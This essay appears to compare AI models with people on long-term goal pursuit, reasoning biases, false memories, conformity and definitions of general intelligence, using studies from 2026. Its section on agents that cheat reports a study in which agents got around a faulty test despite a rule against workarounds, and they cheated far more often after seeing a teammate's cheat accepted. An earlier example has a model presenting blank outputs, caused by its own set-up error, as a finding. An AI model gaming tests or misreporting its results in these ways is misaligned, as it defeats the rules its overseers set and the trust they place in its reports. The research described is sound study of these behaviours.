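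Hardly anyone works for three months without a serious mistake, but people still finish three-month projects because they notice their mistakes and repair them. If the model caught and repaired nine out of ten of the mistakes that would otherwise ruin a task, its 50% horizon would rise tenfold to 160 hours, and it would finish the 40-hour task 84% of the time. A fast rise in horizons could therefore come from better checking, and needn't mean that models have acquired a new way of thinking.

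The assumption of a constant failure rate doesn't fit METR's own data very well. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant failure rate and six attempts at each task, no more than about 7% of the tasks should have come out the same way every time. So most failures seem to depend more on the task than on bad luck that builds up over the hours. The 18% in the example might mean that the model consistently succeeds on about one week-long task in six and consistently fails the others, in which case trying again would rarely help.

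Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't raise its difficulty by a fixed amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

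### METR's update of November 2026

Time horizons have been growing quickly, though the rate depends on the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for the years since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. But METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take.

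METR also had few tasks left that the best models failed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She thought her forecast looked much too low, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

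METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier figures fairly well, since a rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when OpenAI released Astra, means one doubling every four months. METR still had to estimate how long most of the tasks take people.

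The models did much worse at tasks that need judgment. METR had them design evaluations that its own researchers might use, and the researchers found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a busy researcher might still choose not to run a competent design.

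Deciding what is worth measuring is similar to the clerk's decision about which depot to tackle, so this is some of the best available evidence about how well models choose goals. The evidence is still limited, because METR had few such tasks and its staff may have particular tastes in evaluations. Slow feedback is a likely reason for the models' weakness here, since it may take a year to find out whether a research direction is good.

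### Work that has to satisfy a colleague

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's ordinary work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of those two newer models and four others, and again none met the standard for employees.

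One of the October failures was an example of poor revision. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra had kept to its goal and completed the experiment, but it didn't treat a strange result as a reason to check the set-up. A human researcher might well make the same mistake, though a colleague who saw the blanks would probably catch it.

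The standard is strict, since employees' first drafts often need revising too, and work that meets 65% of the requirements can still save someone a lot of time. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If people and models differ only in degree, we would expect the gap to close like this, one task at a time. Models may come to do the judgment tasks well too, but their success with charts doesn't show that they will.

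Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) concludes from such figures that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and calculates that extrapolations from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long.

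Naam's gap is real, but an 80% horizon exaggerates it if some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length. An employee may ask for something impossible or leave out a fact the agent needs. If 15% of tasks are bound to fail for such reasons, the model with the 16-hour horizon has a 0.85 × 0.5^(t/16) chance of completing a task of t hours. Its 50% horizon falls only from 16 hours to about 12, while its 80% horizon falls from about 5 hours to 1.4.

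OpenAI's numbers fit this pattern. If agents finish nearly half of tasks that last two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around ten times Naam's 16 minutes, rather than the roughly three times that a constant failure rate would imply. Long projects are therefore not the main problem. Agents also fail fairly often on short, messy requests, and improving on those may depend more on asking the right question early than on endurance. Messiness also mattered a great deal in METR's original study. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model then succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks.

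### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked about 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

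This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't pursue a difficult goal, but it doesn't show that any single agent could have kept working on the problem for a month. If an agent gave up on an approach or ran out of context, others on the team would carry on.

Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem before announcing a proof in 1993. A referee found a gap, and Wiles needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to get round it. He kept the problem in his own head throughout, and each failed attempt changed how he thought about the next. A research community is a fairer comparison for the 10,000 agents than Wiles, because it also keeps its knowledge in shared records and survives the loss of any member. A whole community can get stuck, though, and agents in a group can copy one another's errors and even their cheating.

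The Clay Mathematics Institute set the problem in 2000, so the agents didn't have to choose their goal. There is a dispute over whether they chose their own method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Either way, the agents must have tried and dropped many intermediate steps, so the result is strong evidence that models can revise a plan when a computer can check its parts.

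A team can't make outside events happen sooner. The proof took eighty-eight hours, less than four days, and needed no new facts from outside. The clerk has to wait until December to find out whether the depot still mislabels its pallets before the holidays, and adding more clerks wouldn't shorten the wait. Somebody, or some record, also has to connect what happens in December with a decision made in January. More agents won't supply that connection if nobody wrote down the reason for the decision.

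### How people hold to a goal

People are not especially good at pursuing goals over weeks either. In a 2016 review, the psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimated that people act on their intentions only about half the time. They forget, put things off or give in to something more pleasant. Wanting the goal more doesn't always help much. In 2002 Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Sheeran gave some students material about exercise and heart disease, which strengthened their intention to exercise. Only 35% of them reported exercising the following week, compared with 38% of students who hadn't received it. In a third group, who received the material and also wrote down when and where they would exercise, 91% reported exercising.

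Writing down a time and place is a small outside support. The students already had the goal but lacked something to bring it to mind at the right moment. A harness can help a model in a similar way by copying the goal back into its context window at every step.

Deadlines are a stronger support. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch compared two classes of professionals who each had to write three papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. The other could choose its own, with a penalty for missing them, and had no obvious reason to pick any date before the last day of the course. Most chose earlier dates anyway, which suggests that they didn't trust themselves to start in time. They still got lower marks than the class with imposed deadlines. In a second experiment, people paid to proofread found the most errors with evenly spaced deadlines and the fewest with a single deadline at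 the end. In a later field experiment by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman, however, many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but doing so did not seem to make them more likely to finish.

Some people go further and arrange to lose something if they fail, which economists call a commitment device. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which they would lose their money if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year.

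People who work towards a goal for months therefore usually rely on a calendar, a boss and deadlines, much as a working model relies on a harness. But these supports make up for different weaknesses. Deadlines help people who know what they ought to do but would rather not do it. Models don't procrastinate in this way. They are more likely to lose the reason for an earlier decision when compaction drops it, and a deadline doesn't prevent that, but people who abandon a goal for a week can usually still say why they had it.

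People also stick to goals for too long. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment in which randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets got a discount while others paid full price. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although both groups had already spent their money. A model that reads in its notes how much work has gone into a plan might make the same mistake, or might drop the plan too readily because it has no stake in it. A good test would change the circumstances halfway through a long task, without warning, and compare how long people and models take to adjust.

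### Choosing what to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models in a game where nobody sets the goal. The player is an apprentice alchemist who, in each round, chooses one of six potions to brew, picks two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. Some potions are easier because they need only two ingredients. Some recipes contain parts of others, so solving one potion can help with another, but nobody tells the player this.

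After a short practice, the player has 144 rounds in which to choose freely. The player is then tested on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes follow from the others. The 175 human players didn't know about the test and got no extra reward for learning recipes. Someone who found one recipe and brewed it 144 times would have had an almost perfect record before the test but failed most of the test itself.

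People mostly explored and gradually learned to make more potions, and they differed a lot from one another. Many also worked around their poor memory by trying ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, so they had to remember only the last combination rather than every failed one. The researchers ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur (a model trained on psychology experiments) 50 times each. Most of these models either settled on a single recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and each model's runs were much alike.

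The models had better memory than the people did, because each prompt contained the history of their own choices, so poor recall is unlikely to explain why they explored less. Having them reason step by step or telling them to act like the students in the original study helped only a little. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words, and when GPT-5.4 played the human version of the game on a computer.

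The models may not have done anything wrong. A player who thinks the aim is to brew potions successfully should stick with a recipe that works, and models spend much of their training learning to succeed at whatever task a prompt seems to describe. People may have explored because repeating one potion 144 times is boring. Still, what they learned proved useful later, though they had no use for it at the time. The clerk learned about the haulier that never scans its pallets in the same way. Epoch AI saw a similar lack of exploration in July, when models that played its board game repeatedly rarely tried a new deck of cards.

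The lack of variety is weaker evidence than it looks, because all fifty runs of GPT-5 come from one system. Comparing them with 175 people is a bit like comparing one person's habits with a crowd's. The lack of variety still matters in practice, because a company that hands thousands of choices to one model will get much the same choice each time. The five models were also about a year old or more by the end of 2026, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main test, so Astra or Fable 5.2 may play differently.

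### Must a general intelligence have its own goals?

Chen and colleagues think that intelligence does not require goals, and they give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions when asked. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus tie intelligence to achieving goals, and others also require a system to form its own goals. Molinaro and colleagues describe research that treats this ability, called autotelicity, as key to flexible learning and to intelligent behaviour more broadly.

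An oracle has to form and adapt goals to give good answers, which resolves part of the disagreement. To prove a hard theorem, it must decide which smaller results to try for and drop those that lead nowhere. The Navier–Stokes agents could plainly do this. But an oracle has no final goal except one that someone gave it.

It's less clear that people at work have many goals of their own. The clerk's goal came from the company, and most of the clerk's colleagues would stop tracing pallets if the company stopped paying them. OpenAI's agents are in a similar position. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Human interns have general intelligence, and they don't set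 a laboratory's priorities either, but their supervisors expect them to learn to do so eventually.

Acting without a request is easy to add, since a harness can ask a model every morning what it should work on and then tell it to do that. Getting a good answer is harder. METR more or less asked models this question when it had them propose evaluations, and the answers weren't good enough to use. On that evidence, models fall short here because their judgment is worse than an expert's. The Oracle example doesn't explain this shortfall, since anyone could ask an oracle the same question and the example assumes it would answer well. Models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" within a year, which makes this look more like a difference in degree.

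Some critics will say that a system that has to be asked every morning doesn't care about anything, and that caring keeps a person working on a problem for seven years. Caring may be what kept Wiles working. For the freight company, it would matter only if a model that doesn't care were less likely to notice in March that the depot was about to close. A long enough trial could test this.

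## Confusion and manipulation

Anyone who works towards a goal for weeks has to deal with people who want to change it. A customer who wants a freight company to pay for a shipment that arrived safely may send a misleading invoice, say that a manager has already approved the claim, or insist that every other haulier pays in such cases. Critics point out that such tricks often work on language models, and that a small change of wording can confuse them. Defenders reply that people are easy to confuse and manipulate too.

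Under Chen and colleagues' parity principle, a mistake that people also make doesn't rule out reasoning, but the person and the model may have made it in different ways. Two pupils may both write that 7 × 8 is 54, one because she misremembered the table and the other because he copied her answer. A teacher could learn more by checking whether they get the same other questions wrong, whether the same help makes both more accurate, and whether a correction stops both from repeating the mistake. Language models may also copy mistakes, because they learn from text by people who make them.

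### Logic puzzles and believable conclusions

In 1968 the psychologist Peter Wason described a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D but then prefer the 3 to the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that under 10% of people get such puzzles right.

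People do much better when the puzzle concerns a familiar rule. If the cards stand for customers in a bar, and the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Psychologists call this a content effect because changing the puzzle's subject changes how well people do, even though the logic is the same.

Content effects also appear when people judge whether a conclusion follows. For example, someone might argue that all vehicles need servicing and lorries need servicing, so lorries are vehicles. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because boilers also need servicing and aren't vehicles. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments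 with unbelievable conclusions, though less often.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same effects in five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and in 2023 they also gave the problems to 985 people in Britain. People and models both accepted believable conclusions too readily. They tended to get the same individual arguments wrong, even after the researchers allowed for the type of content, and the models were more confident about problems that people answered quickly. People and models would show these similarities if they reasoned by a common process.

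The match was less close on the card puzzle. The models generally did better than the people, most of whom scored no better than chance. People typically erred by choosing the two cards named in the rule. The models did this less often, but more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply, such as the F. Another way of scoring the models' answers brought their mistakes closer to people's in some cases. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the content effects. The models may have copied people's bad inferences, like the pupil who copied 54. Or people and models may both have learned that believable statements are usually true, which is a useful shortcut in ordinary life and in predicting ordinary text.

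These results are now dated, and some of the effects soon faded. In 2024 Yax, Anlló and Palminteri compared people with a series of OpenAI models on new versions of classic puzzles. In one of the originals, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself, so the right answer is five cents. The oldest models gave no sensible answer, and the middle generation often made the human mistake. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then did better than the people, as the researchers recount in *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*. The questions that people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models, which suggests that people and models don't use the same process. But asking the middle generation to think step by step made its answers more accurate, just as people who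 take longer tend to answer better.

Later tests of belief bias are consistent with this. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 arguments to judge, and measured how much less accurate each model was when logic and plausibility conflicted than when they agreed. The difference was under two percentage points for the four best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 46.9 points for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

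The large figure is misleading, though. Poddar and colleagues counted arguments with made-up words as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so its score probably reflects a tendency to answer "invalid" more than any human-like bias towards believable conclusions. The low figures for the best models are more trustworthy, because those models got at least 99% of the arguments right.

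Some models still show content effects. Abe and colleagues gave open-weight models 80 card puzzles about duties, such as whether a nurse must wear gloves, and 80 with arbitrary rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all of the duty puzzles but only 70% of the arbitrary ones. People also do better with rules about duties, though nobody tested them on this set of puzzles.

On the card puzzle, the smaller model gpt-oss-20b makes mistakes similar to people's, while the larger gpt-oss-120b makes fewer and different ones. People's errors seem to come from matching, which means choosing the cards the rule mentions and ignoring the word "not". If the rule is that a D does *not* have a 3 on the back, then D and 3 are the right cards, and people who match get the answer right by accident. gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern on rules about duties. It chose the second card it needed 55% of the time when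 neither half of the rule contained a "not", and 95% of the time when a "not" in the second half made the matching card the correct one. gpt-oss-120b made no such mistakes on duties, and on arbitrary rules its mistakes tended to run the other way. It needlessly turned over a card that fitted the second half of the rule 5% of the time when the rule named that card, and 25% of the time when it didn't.

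Looking inside the models may explain this better than counting errors. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues, who found that models learn a way of reasoning that doesn't depend on content but gets mixed up with their knowledge of the world. If so, better training might separate the two, and models with and without a content effect would differ in degree. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) described the mechanism as still poorly understood.

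### False memories and hallucinations

People can also come to remember things that never happened. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short written accounts of four events from their childhood. Relatives had supplied three of the events, but the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant, aged about five, got lost in a shopping mall and an elderly woman came to help. After two interviews, about a quarter of the participants seemed to remember the invented event.

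Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) review the research since then in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*. In 2023 Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people, after publishing their plan. Trained coders judged that 35% had a false memory, though only 8% had a full one. When asked themselves, only 14% of participants said they remembered the event, while another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it.

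Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin then reanalysed the transcripts. The people with supposed false memories mentioned an average of about one and a half of the invented story's six main details, and roughly half of them described something that might really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin put the true rate as low as 4%. Murphy and a colleague replied that some of the six details were badly chosen, such as the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned. Loftus and others added that real memories also gain and lose details. The reply seems fair, but it doesn't rule out that some participants remembered a real event. Rather than rely on the 35%, it's therefore safer to say that suggestion can give some people a false memory and can persuade many more that something happened.

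Plausibility also affects whether people form false memories. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* lists a study of 51 students in which 22% formed at least a partial false memory of a plausible religious event and 6% formed one of an implausible religious event.

Language models also describe events that never happened, and cite court cases and articles that don't exist. People in the industry call this hallucination, but confabulation, a false account given without meaning to deceive, is a closer term. Hallucinating means seeing or hearing something that isn't there, whereas the model produces a false statement. Suppose the freight clerk says he phoned a customer in March when he phoned a different one, and the model says its records contain a call to the customer when they don't. Both have filled a gap with something plausible, and their accounts may contain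 no sign of the error. Outsiders can't easily spot a person's false account either. When 1,006 mock jurors read extracts from Murphy's interviews, they took the false accounts for memories 39% of the time.

The causes probably differ, however. The clerk has mixed up traces of real events, or has mistaken something he imagined for something he did. A model may never have had any record of the event, and may simply continue the text the way such texts usually go. Training can also reward guessing. If a test gives credit for right answers and nothing for a blank, a student does best to answer every question, and a model trained on such tests will learn to do the same. A student who guesses for this reason is bluffing rather than confabulating. The closest parallel to a false memory may be a model that reads a wrong entry in its own notes and builds on it, because that error comes from a stored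 record.

It's also unclear whether a model believes what it writes, and Drouin and colleagues use "confabulation" for false memories that a person believes. Confidence is easier to measure. Participants in the mall experiments were less confident of false memories than of true ones, and described them more briefly. *CogBattery* found that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers are a better guide to their accuracy than the confidence it states, so a model may have the information it needs to express doubt and still not express it. Hallucination and confabulation look alike from outside and may sometimes overlap, but they are not the same thing.

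### Going along with the group

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were working for him, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them on 36.8% of those trials. A later analysis of 44 replications found an average of 25%.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 people, each in a room with five of the researchers' assistants. Hardly anyone made a mistake when the assistants answered correctly, but when the assistants answered wrongly, participants also gave wrong answers 33% of the time. Offering one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced this to 25%. The assistants also influenced opinions: 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the assistants said so, compared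 with 29% when the assistants said the opposite. The average difference across five such questions was 38 percentage points.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 put language models in a similar position. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer, including a written version of the line test. The models were also shown seven supposed participants who all gave the same wrong answer to each question. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time if they reasoned step by step first. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, raised the average by switching 40.8% of the time, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

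Models, like people, also conform more to their own group than to another. In a 1990 experiment, people gave the wrong answer 58% of the time when members of their own group had given it and 8% of the time when members of another group had. The models did so 16.7% and 7.6% of the time, even though some of the groups were defined only by the labels "blue" and "green".

But an ally who gives the right answer does not protect models from conforming as reliably as it protects people. In Asch's experiments, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' main test, an ally from the same group as the majority made no real difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%, so hearing the correct answer made the models more likely to be wrong. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects.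 If the models were conforming for the same reasons as Asch's participants, who presumably found it easier to speak up once someone else had, the ally should have helped.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of the newest models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill the gap in a sentence a hundred times to see which words it preferred. They then offered it a choice that included two of those words, and told it that ten other participants had all picked the one it usually chose less often. On average, the model chose that word 49 percentage points more often than before. The rise was 30 points when the participants had picked a word that the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and there was no rise when their word gave the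 sentence a very different meaning.

When two words are both good, moving towards the one other people chose isn't really a mistake, since there is no right answer and the others may know something. These models resemble people who change their minds about trade unions more than people who misjudge a line. On this evidence, the newest models are easy to sway between plausible answers but hard to push into an absurd one, whereas many people will publicly agree to something they can see is wrong. The comparison is rough, because nobody has tested people on the sentences or these six models on the lines.

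### When one agent cheats

Agents that work in teams can also lead each other to break rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests contained a mistake that made every correct program fail. The instructions forbade workarounds. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test.

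Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

The agents may have taken the acceptance as permission. Just telling lone agents that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. An employee who sees the boss approve something the handbook forbids might also conclude that the handbook no longer applies. But permission can't be the whole explanation. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated, perhaps because the record showed them a method that worked.

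Vaid compares the result to research in which people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. No people took this test, so it doesn't show whether they would have copied the cheat more or less often than the models did. Not all language models share the weakness, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Still, Opus 5.5 resisted every time despite having fixed weights, so fixed weights don't explain why other models give in.

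Dissent helped in Vaid's study. In one experiment without labels, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. The warning worked much less well after the system had accepted the cheat, when 82% still cheated. Vaid's warning explained what was wrong with the test, whereas Soffer and colleagues' ally only gave a different answer. Models may therefore respond to a reason but not to disagreement alone, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

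### After the mistake

People usually stop believing a false memory once someone explains the trick. *Unringing the bell* followed up all 123 participants in Murphy's experiment, and Drouin and colleagues report that the explanation worked for the vast majority, though three still insisted that they had been lost. A clerk who has paid a forged invoice will probably check the next one more carefully, even if the forgery is different. A model won't be more careful in a later session unless someone has written it a note or retrained it.

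Forgetting also has an advantage, because it removes bad lessons. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on the new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A person who has learned that cheating works can't start afresh in this way.

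### One weakness in every copy

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders say they think machine mistakes differ from human ones in their strangeness, not their number or severity. They point out that people have spent centuries learning to guard against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired dealers make mistakes, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Human errors tend to cluster at the edge of what someone knows, and people who lack the knowledge to answer often say so. Schneier and Sanders argue that a model's errors turn up almost anywhere and are worded as confidently as the rest of its output.

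Schneier and Sanders exaggerate how random models' mistakes are, at least for newer models, whose mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* clustered, but in different places from people's. They also list similarities. The wording of a question affects people's answers to opinion polls as well as models' answers. Some ways to manipulate a model, such as pretending to be someone else, resemble ordinary confidence tricks, but others would not fool a person. A company that has trained its staff to spot fraud is therefore only partly prepared to protect a model.

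The number of copies makes this worse. Suppose the company has three clerks check every large claim separately, and a certain kind of forgery gets past each of them one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, it gets past all three one time in a thousand. Three copies of one model have the same weights, and if they also have the same instructions, they may all miss the same forgeries, in which case the fraud still succeeds one time in ten. Wu and colleagues found that a model's answers vary little when it is asked the same question repeatedly, so asking again is a poor substitute for asking someone else. A fraudster can also practise on one copy for as long as he likes and then use whatever works on the others, whereas a clerk would become suspicious after a few attempts.

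People share weaknesses too. More than nine in ten get Wason's puzzle wrong, so a majority vote among clerks would usually get it wrong as well. A developer can also send a repair to every copy of a model on the same day, while a company has to train its clerks one by one. But where people differ, as they did in Bern, some members of a group will usually resist.

Using different models restores some of this variety, as the contrast between gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 suggests, although different models sometimes make very similar errors. Pairing a model with a clerk may restore more. If each misses one forgery in ten and their misses are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both, and fewer do if the two tend to miss different kinds of forgery.

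## What this implies about the gap to general intelligence

By late 2026 the best models had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and could learn a small game in fewer moves than most people who finish it. They still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, and nobody had shown a model that kept improving at a job over months. How close this comes to general intelligence depends heavily on the definition.

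### Four definitions

Chen and colleagues start from the common definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, however it came to do them. ARC Prize's criterion is whether a system can acquire any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. A machine that had every human skill but took years to add another would meet the first standard but not the second.

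In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scoring models on ten human abilities, taken from a theory behind many intelligence tests. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and near zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring lasting information. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a long context window or a search tool as a substitute, because these can hide the gap without closing it. The overall score can also hide it, because a model with full marks on the other nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%. A person with H.M.'s amnesia and full marks on everything else would also score 90%, but couldn't hold most jobs.

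Patel wants an AI that can learn a job. His example, in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. Patel (2026) said in November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but still couldn't be his video editor.

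| Definition | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does almost all cognitive tasks a person can (Chen and colleagues) | Proofs of famous open problems (measured) | Work below Epoch AI's standard for employees (graders' judgment) | Arguable either way (judgment) |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter (measured) | No demonstration of learning a whole profession (judgment) | Met for small games (measured), unproven for the rest (judgment) |
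| Matches a profile of human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Expert-level mathematics (measured) | Memory storage near zero in 2025 (measured); newer models take better notes, which may not count (judgment) | Probably not met (judgment) |
| Learns a job over months (Patel) | Better play after ten board games, about a working week (measured) | Little benefit from further games (measured); GPT-6 can't replace his editor (Patel's judgment) | Not met (judgment) |

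The verdicts depend more on judgment than the evidence does, because they use words such as "almost all" and "any", which cover more cases than anyone can test. The ARC-AGI-3 result also counts only for those who accept the harness as part of the learner.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) defends changing his definition of general intelligence. He wrote that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he decided that his definition had been too narrow. He now requires a system that could completely automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics who revise their standard after each success, but Patel's revision is easier to defend because models passed the tests he had thought sufficient, then failed to do the work he had expected of them.

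### Do developers need a new method?

Critics who find that models can't learn a job as people do often conclude that developers need a new method, that general intelligence is a long way off, and that AI will have little effect on the economy. Any one of these conclusions could be true without the others.

Patel gives an example of why more of the present training might not be enough. A biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks this overlooks why people are worth hiring. Each lab prepares its slides differently, but a new colleague can learn to read them without the lab building a training pipeline. Workers deal with a hundred such details a day, and the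 details keep changing. If developers had to prepare training for each one, more training of the same sort would never cover them all, and the difference between people and models would be one of kind in the resource sense.

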